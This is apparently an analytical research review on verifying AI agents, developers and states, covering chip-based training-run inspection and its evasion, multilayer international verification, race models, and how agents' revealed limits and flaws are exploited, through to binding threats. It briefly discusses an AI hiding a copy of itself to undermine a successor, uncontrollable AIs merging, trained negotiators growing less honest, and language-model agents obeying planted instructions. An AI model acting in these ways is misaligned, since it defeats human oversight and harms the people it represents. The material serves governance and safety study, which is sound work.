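Other problems are harder to solve with programming. One of the AIs could hide a copy of itself or some assets and work against the successor later. If the successor is a neural network, both AIs can watch its training and confirm the data and code but still not know what goals it has learned. They would also need hardware that both trust. Dai's comparison with existing AIs still holds, because supervising the construction jointly at least prevents either side from secretly substituting something else.

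Human control could also prevent AIs from merging. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could probably not merge with one that doesn't. If merging made AIs more competitive, developers who kept their systems under human control would be at a disadvantage.

Two agents could apply the same idea on a much smaller scale by writing a short program for a single deal. They would both read it, choose the hardware together, and transfer only the money or data the deal requires. The program could be simple enough for both to predict, and neither agent would have to reveal its own code or give up its existence.

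## Verifiable claims between AI developers and between states

The companies and governments behind AI agents, like the agents themselves, have trouble verifying what others are doing. Two developers might both prefer to test their next models for another six months, yet each may release early because it can't tell whether the other is waiting. Agents can copy and run another agent's program, but nobody can do that with a company that has thousands of staff, many data centres and many secrets. Proposals for checking developers and states therefore rely on auditors, chip records and witnesses as well as cryptography.

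### Claims that outsiders can test

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethics principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether the companies followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) called on developers to make verifiable claims, defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to qualify, but a developer could state that an outside team spent four weeks before release trying to get the model to help with a cyberattack, and publish the team's results. This standard is looser than cryptographic proof, because the evidence may leave some doubt and readers may have to trust whoever gathered it.

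Some of the recommended mechanisms are institutional. Outside auditors can assess a company instead of leaving it to assess itself, and "red teams" can attack a system to find how people might misuse it. Companies can also pay people who report safety flaws or bias, and share records of incidents.

Software can provide other evidence. An audit trail records how a developer built and used a system, so a regulator could trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's crash. Interpretability research may reveal why a system acts as it does, and privacy-preserving methods let a developer back up a promise to protect users' data.

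The hardware mechanisms include secure chips and precise measurement of computing power, or compute. A company that claims to use a fifth of its compute for safety research could then support the claim with figures. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to pay for more compute for academics, who often can't afford to check companies' results.

One of their questions was whether a developer can verify that its competitors will follow good practice instead of cutting corners. Most of these mechanisms help with that only indirectly. Paying people to report flaws may improve a released product, but it provides no evidence about a model the company hasn't announced. Brundage and colleagues accept that verification alone isn't enough, because some important claims can't be verified and developers also need a reason to behave well.

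### Checking a training run from chip records

Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than code. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way for inspectors to use those chips to check a developer's training runs without seeing its models or data. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The rule they enforce might ban runs above a certain size, or forbid training on code for cyberattacks. The scheme works like this:

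1. Governments track chips from the few companies that make them, so inspectors know how many each developer owns.
2. At random moments, built-in software briefly freezes each chip and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. It records a hash of the copy, and the developer stores the copy itself.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and the weights at intermediate stages.
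4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer supplies a hashed transcript of the run that produced it. The two sides then check together, without exposing the contents, that this run would have led to those weights.
6. Inspectors check whether the run obeyed the rule.

The random timing in step 2 prevents a developer from swapping in harmless weights just before a scheduled copy. Step 5 relies on each chip holding millions or billions of numbers that the data and settings almost completely determine, so it should be very hard to invent a harmless training run that ends in the same numbers.

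Shavit left the details of step 5 as an open problem. Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, and even a faithful repeat would give slightly different numbers. Inspectors therefore need a test that takes less computation and detects fakes while tolerating small differences.

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, because one incriminating record is enough. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and uses 4,030 of them for a year on a forbidden run of about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. (Shavit assumes the chips work at full speed.) If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip then has a 0.0403 × 0.95 = 3.8% chance of holding evidence. The chance that all *n* inspections miss the run is (1 − 0.038)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to about 10% after 60 inspections.

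The developer would gain little by finishing sooner, because a faster run needs more chips. It would do better to spread the run across many companies. If the 4,030 chips were scattered among 10 million worldwide, inspectors would need to examine about 6,000 chips a year. Shavit estimated that a smaller run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, on chips three times as fast, would require 232,000 inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who checked nuclear facilities for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

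The scheme has gaps that more inspectors wouldn't close. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish this from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. A chipmaker that colluded with a developer could secretly add a way to switch off the recording. Once a forbidden model exists, people can copy its weights undetected and run it on consumer hardware.

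### Six layers for checking a state

A state that wanted to cheat could misreport what its known data centres do or build secret ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that inspectors would have to establish four facts:

- The state's declared models and their outputs came from the training and use that it reported.
- Those models have the properties that the rules require.
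- Its known data centres aren't doing undeclared work.
- It has no large hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips.

A cheating state would choose the method that inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a false report 95% of the time but find a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, the state would build a hidden data centre.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. A full version of each could in principle establish all four facts by itself.

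| Layer | What it could reveal | What it leaves open | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | What each chip has been running, from its own logs | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing | Some features are common, but others need research |
| **Network taps** | Differences between declared work and the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips | Needs suitable taps and small data centres that both sides trust |
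| **Analog sensors**, such as power meters | Work that the declared uses don't account for | Small uses can hide within the margin of error, and faked data may pass a partial repeat | Needs better sensors, tests and tamper-proof enclosures |
| **Whistleblowers** | Violations that staff know about | Accomplices may be few and loyal | Needs little preparation |
| **Interviews with staff** | Inconsistent accounts | Accomplices may lie well | Needs little preparation |
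| **National intelligence** | Hidden sites and plans, through spying and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the evidence | States already do this |

The three layers that depend on people could give some assurance soon. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They want to speed up that research with funding, pilot schemes and contests to break the designs.

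Several weak layers of verification can make a strong check if they fail independently. If three layers each had an even chance of catching a violation, the violation would escape all three only one time in eight. But a government that can frighten its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and might leave foreign spies with fewer sources.

These layers cover only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, because monitoring smaller ones could mean intruding on consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues also distinguish checking that a rule is followed from choosing a good rule. A state might prove that its model scored below the limit on an agreed test of biological weapons knowledge, but the test could still fail to detect that the model is dangerous.

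Other proposals make different assumptions about how willing states are to cooperate. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes strong political support for an agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that paper, it helps to know where AI chips are, how states use them and what the resulting models can do. Harack, Trager and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) analyses several possible agreements. The think tank IAPS, which contributed to that work, says the analysis uses pessimistic technical and political assumptions to make its conclusions more robust. Pessimistic assumptions provide the more useful test, because governments that already trusted each other would need less verification.

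### Compute as a measure of capability

All these schemes track compute because chips are physical and people can count them. But the danger comes from what a model can do, which may not match the compute it uses. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that new AI laws largely assumed that better models would come from more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Companies were already improving their models in other ways, such as giving them longer to reason before answering.

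Figures from Anthropic make this problem more pressing. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Kaplan also reported that algorithmic progress contributed most to recent growth in capabilities, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

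At full speed, 3,200 H100 chips can carry out 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year. If better algorithms produced an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, 320 chips would be enough, fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues' layers cover. Inspectors using Shavit's scheme could lower their threshold to match, but they would need about ten times as many inspections.

The forum user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) saw Kaplan's figures as very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored chips might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user replied that the figures describe most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. A limit on compute could therefore still slow the leading projects, but it would protect less against smaller ones that catch up later.

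Developers could instead limit a measure of ability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before any further training. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, but described drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, so a company could stay within a loss limit while its models became much better at AI research.

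A third possibility is to limit what companies do with their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job and regularly publish the share of its compute used to make models more capable, with an outside auditor checking the figures. In their example, slowing development means reducing this share from 66% to 20%. A company might still rent chips elsewhere or label capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen think their basic method wouldn't withstand such evasion, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

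Deciding which work counts as capability research is hard because much safety research also improves capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. Counting everything a company does would be simpler, but a limit on capability research would then also restrict safety research and public access.

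### Why rivals refuse inspection

Even a reliable inspection may harm a state more than the agreement benefits it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the access inspectors need to catch cheating can threaten the security of the state they inspect. They found evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their count, these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

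Suppose a mutual limit on AI is worth 10 to a state. The state gains 30 if it breaks the limit unnoticed and loses 20 if inspectors find out. If they catch violations with probability *d*, breaking the limit is worth 30(1 − *d*) − 20*d* = 30 − 50*d* on average. The state therefore keeps to the limit only if *d* is at least 0.4. But if inspections that thorough also expose secrets, and the state loses 12 as a result, it does better without an agreement. If a narrower inspection caught just as many violations and the state lost only 3, the agreement would leave it better off by 7.

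AI may make this trade-off worse, because the weights, data and code that could prove what a developer has trained are also what a thief would most want. A spy who copies a model's weights can run the model almost at once, whereas one who sees a missile still has to build it. Baker and colleagues therefore regard confidentiality as essential to any agreement, and warn that careless verification could also hinder innovation and concentrate power in inspectors' hands.

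### How knowing a rival's progress affects a race

Openness can be dangerous even if nobody steals anything. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and losing to a team that avoids disaster at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are.

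Take two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and let *e* be 1, so that each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The model then gives these results:

| What each team knows | The winner's level of safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 42% |

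A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's gains too little from cutting safety to justify the risk. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety. If both capabilities are public and one team leads by only 0.2, it can't set its safety level above 0.2 without letting a rival that takes no precautions overtake it. At a safety level of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80%.

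These results depend on the parameter values. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1 and *e* is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public. The chance is still zero when neither team knows any capability, including its own, but that is hardly realistic, since developers can test their own models. Of the other two cases, secrecy is not always the safer one.

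The model also assumes that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where a lead only makes victory more likely. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. When capabilities are revealed, rivals who learn that they are far apart have less reason to cut safety, while those who learn that they are close compete harder. Publishing two developers' progress could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how far apart they are.

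### Proving compliance without revealing capability

The danger in these models comes from revealing how capable a team is, while an agreement on safety requires a team to reveal only how careful it is. Suppose the two teams in the first example know only their own capabilities, and each can bind itself to full safety if the other does the same. A team with a capability of 1 wins half the time with or without the agreement, but the agreement raises its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5, because without it the team would choose a safety level of only 0.5. In this example, every team with a capability between 0 and 2 gains from the agreement without having to disclose its capability.

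The main reply to the case for secrecy is that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets, as Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification*. These tools include zero-knowledge proofs and attestations of safety test results. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) also recommends confidential verification to reduce the risk of an AI arms race.

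But proof that a developer has followed a rule may also reveal something about its capability. If it proves that a training run used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, rivals learn an upper limit. If they then ask for proof that it used fewer than 10<sup>25</sup>, a refusal suggests that it used more, just as a seller's silence about a machine suggests that the machine is bad. Many safety rules depend on capability. If a rule requires extra security for any model that can help design a biological weapon, a developer that installs the extra security reveals that its model probably can.

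Proofs about declared models also provide no evidence about whether a state has a secret data centre. To rule one out, others have to search for chips and buildings, question staff or gather intelligence, all of which may reveal far more than a narrow proof. A state that fears attack may be willing to prove how it trained a model but unwilling to disclose where all its data centres are.

### Audits and legal powers at the end of 2026

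In practice, outsiders could check much less than these proposals envisage. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord had no deadlines until December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies then promised to set up internal safety teams and engage outside auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, meant to ensure that models don't gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. But the pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to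 finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

US law places few additional requirements on developers. An executive order of June 2026 provides for the government and trusted partners to see some frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* notes that the order explicitly creates no requirement for a licence or advance approval.

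The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act, which it has been able to enforce against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents. If these don't settle whether a provider has complied, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider may have to give access to the model's source code. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company therefore can't simply withhold evidence from the Commission as it might from an auditor it has hired. But these powers don't extend to a model that a foreign government develops in secret for its own use.

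A voluntary audit can still produce findings that a company might not welcome. In 2026, METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, gained extensive access to Anthropic's private data. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

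The same audit illustrates the conflict between openness and secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement on much of the evidence.

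Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

An audit of one company may be enough for its customers or a regulator, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would also want to know that the auditor was independent and saw everything relevant, and that the company will still be complying next month. Even a perfect audit of Anthropic would not commit OpenAI to anything. In a check between rivals, each side's restraint has to depend on verified restraint by the other, and each must be able to detect a breach before it loses much by waiting. The six signatories could move towards this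 by having their auditors apply the same tests and report at the same time, but the December commitments don't require it.

Checks between states are harder still, because a government may control the data centres, the staff and even the auditors. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that governments should support tools that would let both countries slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other. Such tools probably need public money, since companies have little reason to pay for devices that would let a foreign government monitor their chips.

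## How revealed weaknesses can be exploited

States refuse inspections partly because they fear how a rival would use the findings, and AI agents have the same reason for caution. Exploitation here means using what a party has revealed to make it worse off than if it had kept that information private. A seller who learns the most a buyer will pay and charges close to that amount hasn't exploited the buyer if they would otherwise have made no deal.

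An agent may reveal a limit (the worst deal it would accept), a flaw (an input or situation that makes it err), or a position (an asset that someone can strike, such as a data centre). A counterpart that learns a limit can take a larger share of a deal but still needs the deal, whereas one that learns a flaw or a position may be able to do without a deal.

### What a visible limit costs

In the earlier example, buyers' limits are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the good costs the seller nothing to supply. If the seller can't see a buyer's limit and charges a price *p*, the chance of a sale is (100 − *p*)/100 and the average revenue is *p*(100 − *p*)/100. Revenue is highest at $50, where half the buyers buy and the seller gets $25 on average. Those who buy have an average limit of $75, so they gain $25 on average, or $12.50 averaged over all buyers. If the seller can see each buyer's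 limit, it charges exactly that much and everyone buys.

| | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit hidden** | $25 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| **Limit visible** | $50 | $0 | $50 |

Total welfare rises because buyers with limits below $50 now get the good. But a buyer with a limit of $80 used to gain $30 and now gains nothing, so the seller has exploited that buyer. A buyer with a limit of $40 gains nothing either way. A researcher who measured only total welfare would count this change as a success.

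The increase in the total can also disappear. Suppose buyers must spend $2 investigating the good before they know what it is worth to them. If their limits will stay hidden, they expect to gain $12.50, so the $2 is worth spending. If they expect the seller to see their limits, they expect only to lose the $2, so they stay away and nobody gains.

### What language models do with a limit

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests an agent selling a used car for $15,000 with a secret minimum of $12,000. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) put 17 language models through similar sales and consumer disputes, and they revealed their client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In one dispute, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165 but threatened a formal complaint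 if the two sides couldn't agree on at least $145, and it got exactly $145.

In Liu's tests, a simple rule-based negotiator faced a program that, once it learned the negotiator's limit, offered exactly that and refused to move. The negotiator won 70% of the best available gain, but won nothing when Liu added one sentence stating its limit. Liu calls this a worst case, because negotiators built on language models often fail to use the other side's limit even when they know it.

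Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that knowing the other side's limit could even backfire. They had five models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap, sometimes telling one side the other's limit. When the seller was told the buyer's limit, the buyer's average share of the gains was 15 to 18 percentage points higher than when neither side knew the other's limit. Telling the buyer the seller's limit likewise helped the seller, by 5 to 21 points. The uninformed side made ambitious offers, and the informed side moved towards them.

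More complicated deals produced a similar result. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery and warranty. On a scale where 1 is an agent's ideal deal, giving the seller a ranked list of what the buyer wanted lowered the seller's average score from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719. The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood such lists, but sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting enough in return. The missing skill may have been predicting the other side's next action. Among the trained negotiators studied in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), those that did this better got better results, while skill at inferring the other side's preferences made little difference.

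Some evidence suggests that a seller can exploit knowledge of a buyer's limit. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supplier with costs of 40 bargained with a purchaser who would pay up to 120. When the supplier knew this ceiling, it took as much as 56% of the gains, and in a second version with different numbers it took up to 68%. But each condition was run only three times, and the results were uneven. In the second version, a supplier that knew only that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative almost never reached a deal.

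Training can turn a poor exploiter into a good one. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model to maximise its own profit. Trained buyers that knew the seller's limit moved the price in their favour by about 45% of the available gain. With one training method, sellers that knew the buyer's limit pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer, so buyers lost money by trading. The trained models also became less honest. Ordinary models use knowledge of a limit badly, but that doesn't make it safe for an agent to reveal its own, because the other side may have trained its negotiator.

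### Flaws in game-playing programs

Games provide the clearest evidence of how an opponent can exploit a flaw. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), researchers trained attackers against players in simulated physical contests. The attackers received less than 3% as much training as their victims and behaved in ways that looked almost random, but they reliably won.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacker that could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo, they produced an attacker that won more than 97% of games against it at a superhuman setting. Even amateurs could beat the attacker, but it beat KataGo by luring it into a type of position that KataGo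 misjudged. KataGo typically remained more than 99% confident of winning until shortly before it lost a large group of stones.

Someone can also find a flaw in one program and use it against another. Wang and colleagues' attacking program won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other strong Go programs. But one of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacking program's games and used the same strategy to beat several programs without a computer's help. Keeping an agent's code private may therefore offer little protection if the agent closely resembles a public model.

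Repairing the flaw proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on the dangerous positions.** This cut the original attacker's win rate to zero, but further training brought it back up to 92%.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The defended program beat earlier attackers, but a newly trained one won 81% of games, using less than 5% as much computing power as the program's own training. It did worse when the program searched further ahead.
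- **A different type of neural network.** The new program had the same weakness.

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a game in which a program guards a password. Within ten attempts, automated defenders had closed the gaps so that none of the attackers tested could get the password. But those attackers had developed against older defences. Tseng and colleagues' defences also worked against old attackers, but failed when new attackers could train against them.

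### What inside access adds

Wang and colleagues' attacker had no access to KataGo's weights, so an opponent can find serious flaws without full transparency. Seeing inside an agent makes the search faster. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), Casper, Killian and colleagues trained attackers in a simulated football game and let some of them see their target's internal calculations. The best of these did as well after 5 million training steps as attackers without this access did after 50 million, and they went on to become stronger.

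Casper and colleagues argue that such methods usually help defenders, because developers can see inside their own systems and attackers usually can't. But agents that let one another see inside them give up this advantage.

There is less evidence on how much inside access helps against language models. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found that models' internal activity contained concerns, such as fear of exploitation, that were missing from their written reasoning. An opponent that could read this activity might learn how much pressure to apply, even if the written reasoning revealed nothing.

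A model's instructions may be more useful to an opponent, because they often include its limit and its plan. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents, which then took part in about 120,000 negotiations. The agent that claimed the most value sent messages that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed they could. However, it ranked in the bottom 4% of agents for opponents' satisfaction, which hurt its overall ranking. A bad rating might deter an agent that expects to meet the same partners again, but not one making a single large deal.

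All the agents in the competition used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Liu's more recent tests suggest that the problem remains. When the other side's message contained a planted instruction, the models followed it in 5% to 57% of cases.

### Revealed positions

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, country B kept inspectors out because they would have learned where its army was weak. Secrecy can also protect a data centre, if a rival doesn't know which site to attack. Once an inspection reveals the site, editing code won't restore that protection, and moving the data centre could take years.

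Records that look harmless can also reveal someone's location. *Transparency* (Weller, 2017), a survey of when openness helps and harms, quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and CIA, as saying "We kill people based on metadata." Metadata are facts about a message other than its content, such as who sent it and when. An agent that kept all its data secret but proved where its program was running could similarly expose its owner.

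### When openness is mutual

If both sides disclose information, the advantages may cancel out. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues told both sides each other's limits, the models split the gains almost equally, with buyers getting 50% to 56%. But mutual disclosure doesn't help the buyers in the pricing example, because the seller still sets the price even if they know that the good costs the seller nothing.

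When agents have flaws, the result of revealing their code depends on how well each can use what it sees. Suppose two agents show each other their code, which lets them cooperate and gain 5 each, but each also has a flaw. An agent that finds the other's flaw gains 6, and the other loses 10.

| Chance of finding the other's flaw | Agent A's average gain | Agent B's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% | 5 + 3 − 5 = 3 | 5 + 3 − 5 = 3 |
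| A 80%, B 20% | 5 + 4.8 − 2 = 7.8 | 5 + 1.2 − 8 = −1.8 |

In the second case, B should refuse, even though both agents would reveal the same amount. Each agent's gains from exploitation exactly offset its losses only if the two are equally good at finding flaws and exploitation transfers value without destroying any.

It is hard to predict which side will be better at exploiting the other, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the stronger agent is better placed to spot a flaw and act on it. Anthropic ran *Project Deal*, a week-long market in which AI agents traded on behalf of its employees, to find out whether stronger models would have an advantage. According to Liu, model quality affected prices in Anthropic's trading pilots, but users did not notice the difference. People who don't notice that they are getting worse deals have no reason to switch to a better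 agent or demand more privacy.

General ability isn't the only thing that matters, however. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models created more value when bargaining with private information, but how that value was divided varied markedly with which companies had made the models. In Go, an attacker that lost to amateurs could beat a superhuman program because it had trained specifically against that program. If an agent publishes its code and then stays the same, every opponent can train against it for as long as it likes.

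Openness can also harm people when nobody sets out to exploit them. In Weller's example, six cars must cross a road network by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars using it, and a wide stretch, which takes 50 minutes plus one minute per car. Three cars take each route, and everyone arrives after 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

Then all the drivers learn about a shortcut that connects the two narrow stretches and takes 10 minutes plus one minute for each car on it. Two of them use it, so each narrow stretch now carries four cars. The drivers who take the shortcut need 40 + 12 + 40 = 92 minutes, and the others need 40 + 52 = 92. Everyone arrives nine minutes later than before, even though the information was true and everyone had it. No driver can save time by switching back alone. If only a few drivers knew about the shortcut, they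 would save time and slightly delay the rest.

Transparency can also backfire on people who ask for it to protect themselves. Weller describes work by the economist Andrea Prat on investors who watch how their fund managers make decisions. A manager watched this way may ignore useful private knowledge and do what investors expect a competent manager to do. Prat offers this as a reason US pension funds, whose managers explain their strategies to investors, did worse in the stock market than mutual funds, whose investors usually see only the returns. People who supervise an AI agent might similarly learn more by checking its results than by judging every step it takes.

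### Revealing less, later or to someone else

Agents can reduce these risks by revealing their commitments but not their limits. A seller needs to know that a buyer's agent will pay on delivery, but doesn't need to know the most the agent would pay. A private comparison of offers can show whether a deal is possible. With conditional disclosure, a buyer could even reveal its limit safely. If the seller in the pricing example first committed to splitting every gain equally, a buyer with a limit of $80 would gain $40 instead of $30. No buyer would do worse than with a hidden limit, and the seller would still earn $25 on average.

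*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) explains how an agent can reveal its negotiating limit without stating it, through how quickly it replies, how large its concessions are and how many rounds it takes to settle. The paper proposes adding randomness to the agent's behaviour, but it considers only opponents that observe the agent, not those that also vary their own offers to test it.

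Liu tried several safeguards on one model. A checklist of the agent's duties did not significantly improve its overall performance. A code check on binding actions stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but not disclosures, because it didn't cover the agent's messages. It might be safer to keep the limit from the language model and have a separate program approve or reject each deal, although the other side could still learn something from the rejections.

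A developer can also look for flaws before opening an agent to others. The experiments in Go suggest that this search will miss some, and that an attacker may need far less computing power than the defender. But an imperfect defence can still work if finding a flaw costs an attacker more than they could gain from it. Wang and colleagues found that attacking KataGo took more computing power per unit of success after its developers had trained it on the dangerous positions. They thought that much more of this training might make KataGo too expensive to exploit. That might be enough to protect an agent that buys office supplies, but not one that manages a large fund, where an attacker could gain much more.

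The remaining option is to give access to a neutral inspector instead of the other side. Weller recommends giving private information only to partners one already trusts, because information gives its recipient power. Weller also distinguishes audits by an expert or regulator from explanations that a company gives to influence its audience. Such an explanation can be accurate and still mislead, because the company may have picked it from many accurate ones.

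An inspector could confirm that a data centre exists without saying where it is, and could report flaws only to the developer. If it refused to certify an agent, the agent's counterparts would still learn that something was wrong, and might look for the flaw themselves. The inspector would also hold information about the weaknesses of everyone it had inspected, which a thief could steal all at once. It would therefore be safer for the inspector to work on the developer's premises and take away only its conclusions.

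## Verified threats and extortion

An agent that keeps all its weaknesses private can still lose from verification, because a counterpart can use verification tools to prove that it would carry out a threat. Extortion is getting a concession by threatening harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to inflict. For example, a company that offers to call off a smear campaign for a fee is extorting its target if the fee is all it would gain from the campaign. A customer who threatens to switch to a cheaper supplier isn't committing extortion, because it would gain by switching.

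### Why the same tools serve promises and threats

Promises and threats both need binding because, when the time comes, the agent would rather not do what it said. A buyer who has the goods would rather keep the money, and an extortionist whose victim has refused would rather not spend money on hurting the victim. An agent can bind itself by leaving a deposit with a program that returns it only if the agent does what it announced. The deposit can secure a promise to pay on delivery or, equally well, a threat to publish a rival's secrets. Similarly, hardware that can attest to the rule "if the other side doesn't do X, do Y" can do so whatever X and Y are.

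Threats can also take fewer resources to back than promises, because an agent that gets what it wants has to keep its promise but never has to carry out its threat.

### A demand for 3 and a threat of 10

Suppose an attacker demands 3 from a target and threatens harm of 10. Inflicting the harm would leave the attacker 2 worse off, and the two will never meet again.

If the target can't verify the threat, it should refuse. The attacker would then lose 2 by carrying out the threat and nothing by dropping it, so it would drop the threat and both would end up with 0. As the Effective Altruism Foundation's 2020 agenda explains, a rational agent would never carry out a one-off threat like this. But people typically reject unfair splits in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Rejecting a split amounts to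 carrying out a threat at a loss to oneself, and AI systems may acquire such habits in training.

Now suppose the attacker leaves a deposit of more than 2, which it loses if the target refuses to pay and the attacker does no harm. Carrying out the threat, which costs 2, is then cheaper than dropping it. A target that can verify this pays 3 to avoid losing 10, and the attacker never has to spend the 2.

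The target can protect itself by committing first, for example by leaving a deposit that it loses if it ever pays an extortionist. If the deposit is more than 7, the target would lose more by paying than by suffering the harm. An attacker that sees this deposit knows that it would lose 2 and gain nothing by making a binding threat, so it doesn't make one.

| Commitments | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|
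| The attacker can't prove its threat | 0 | 0 |
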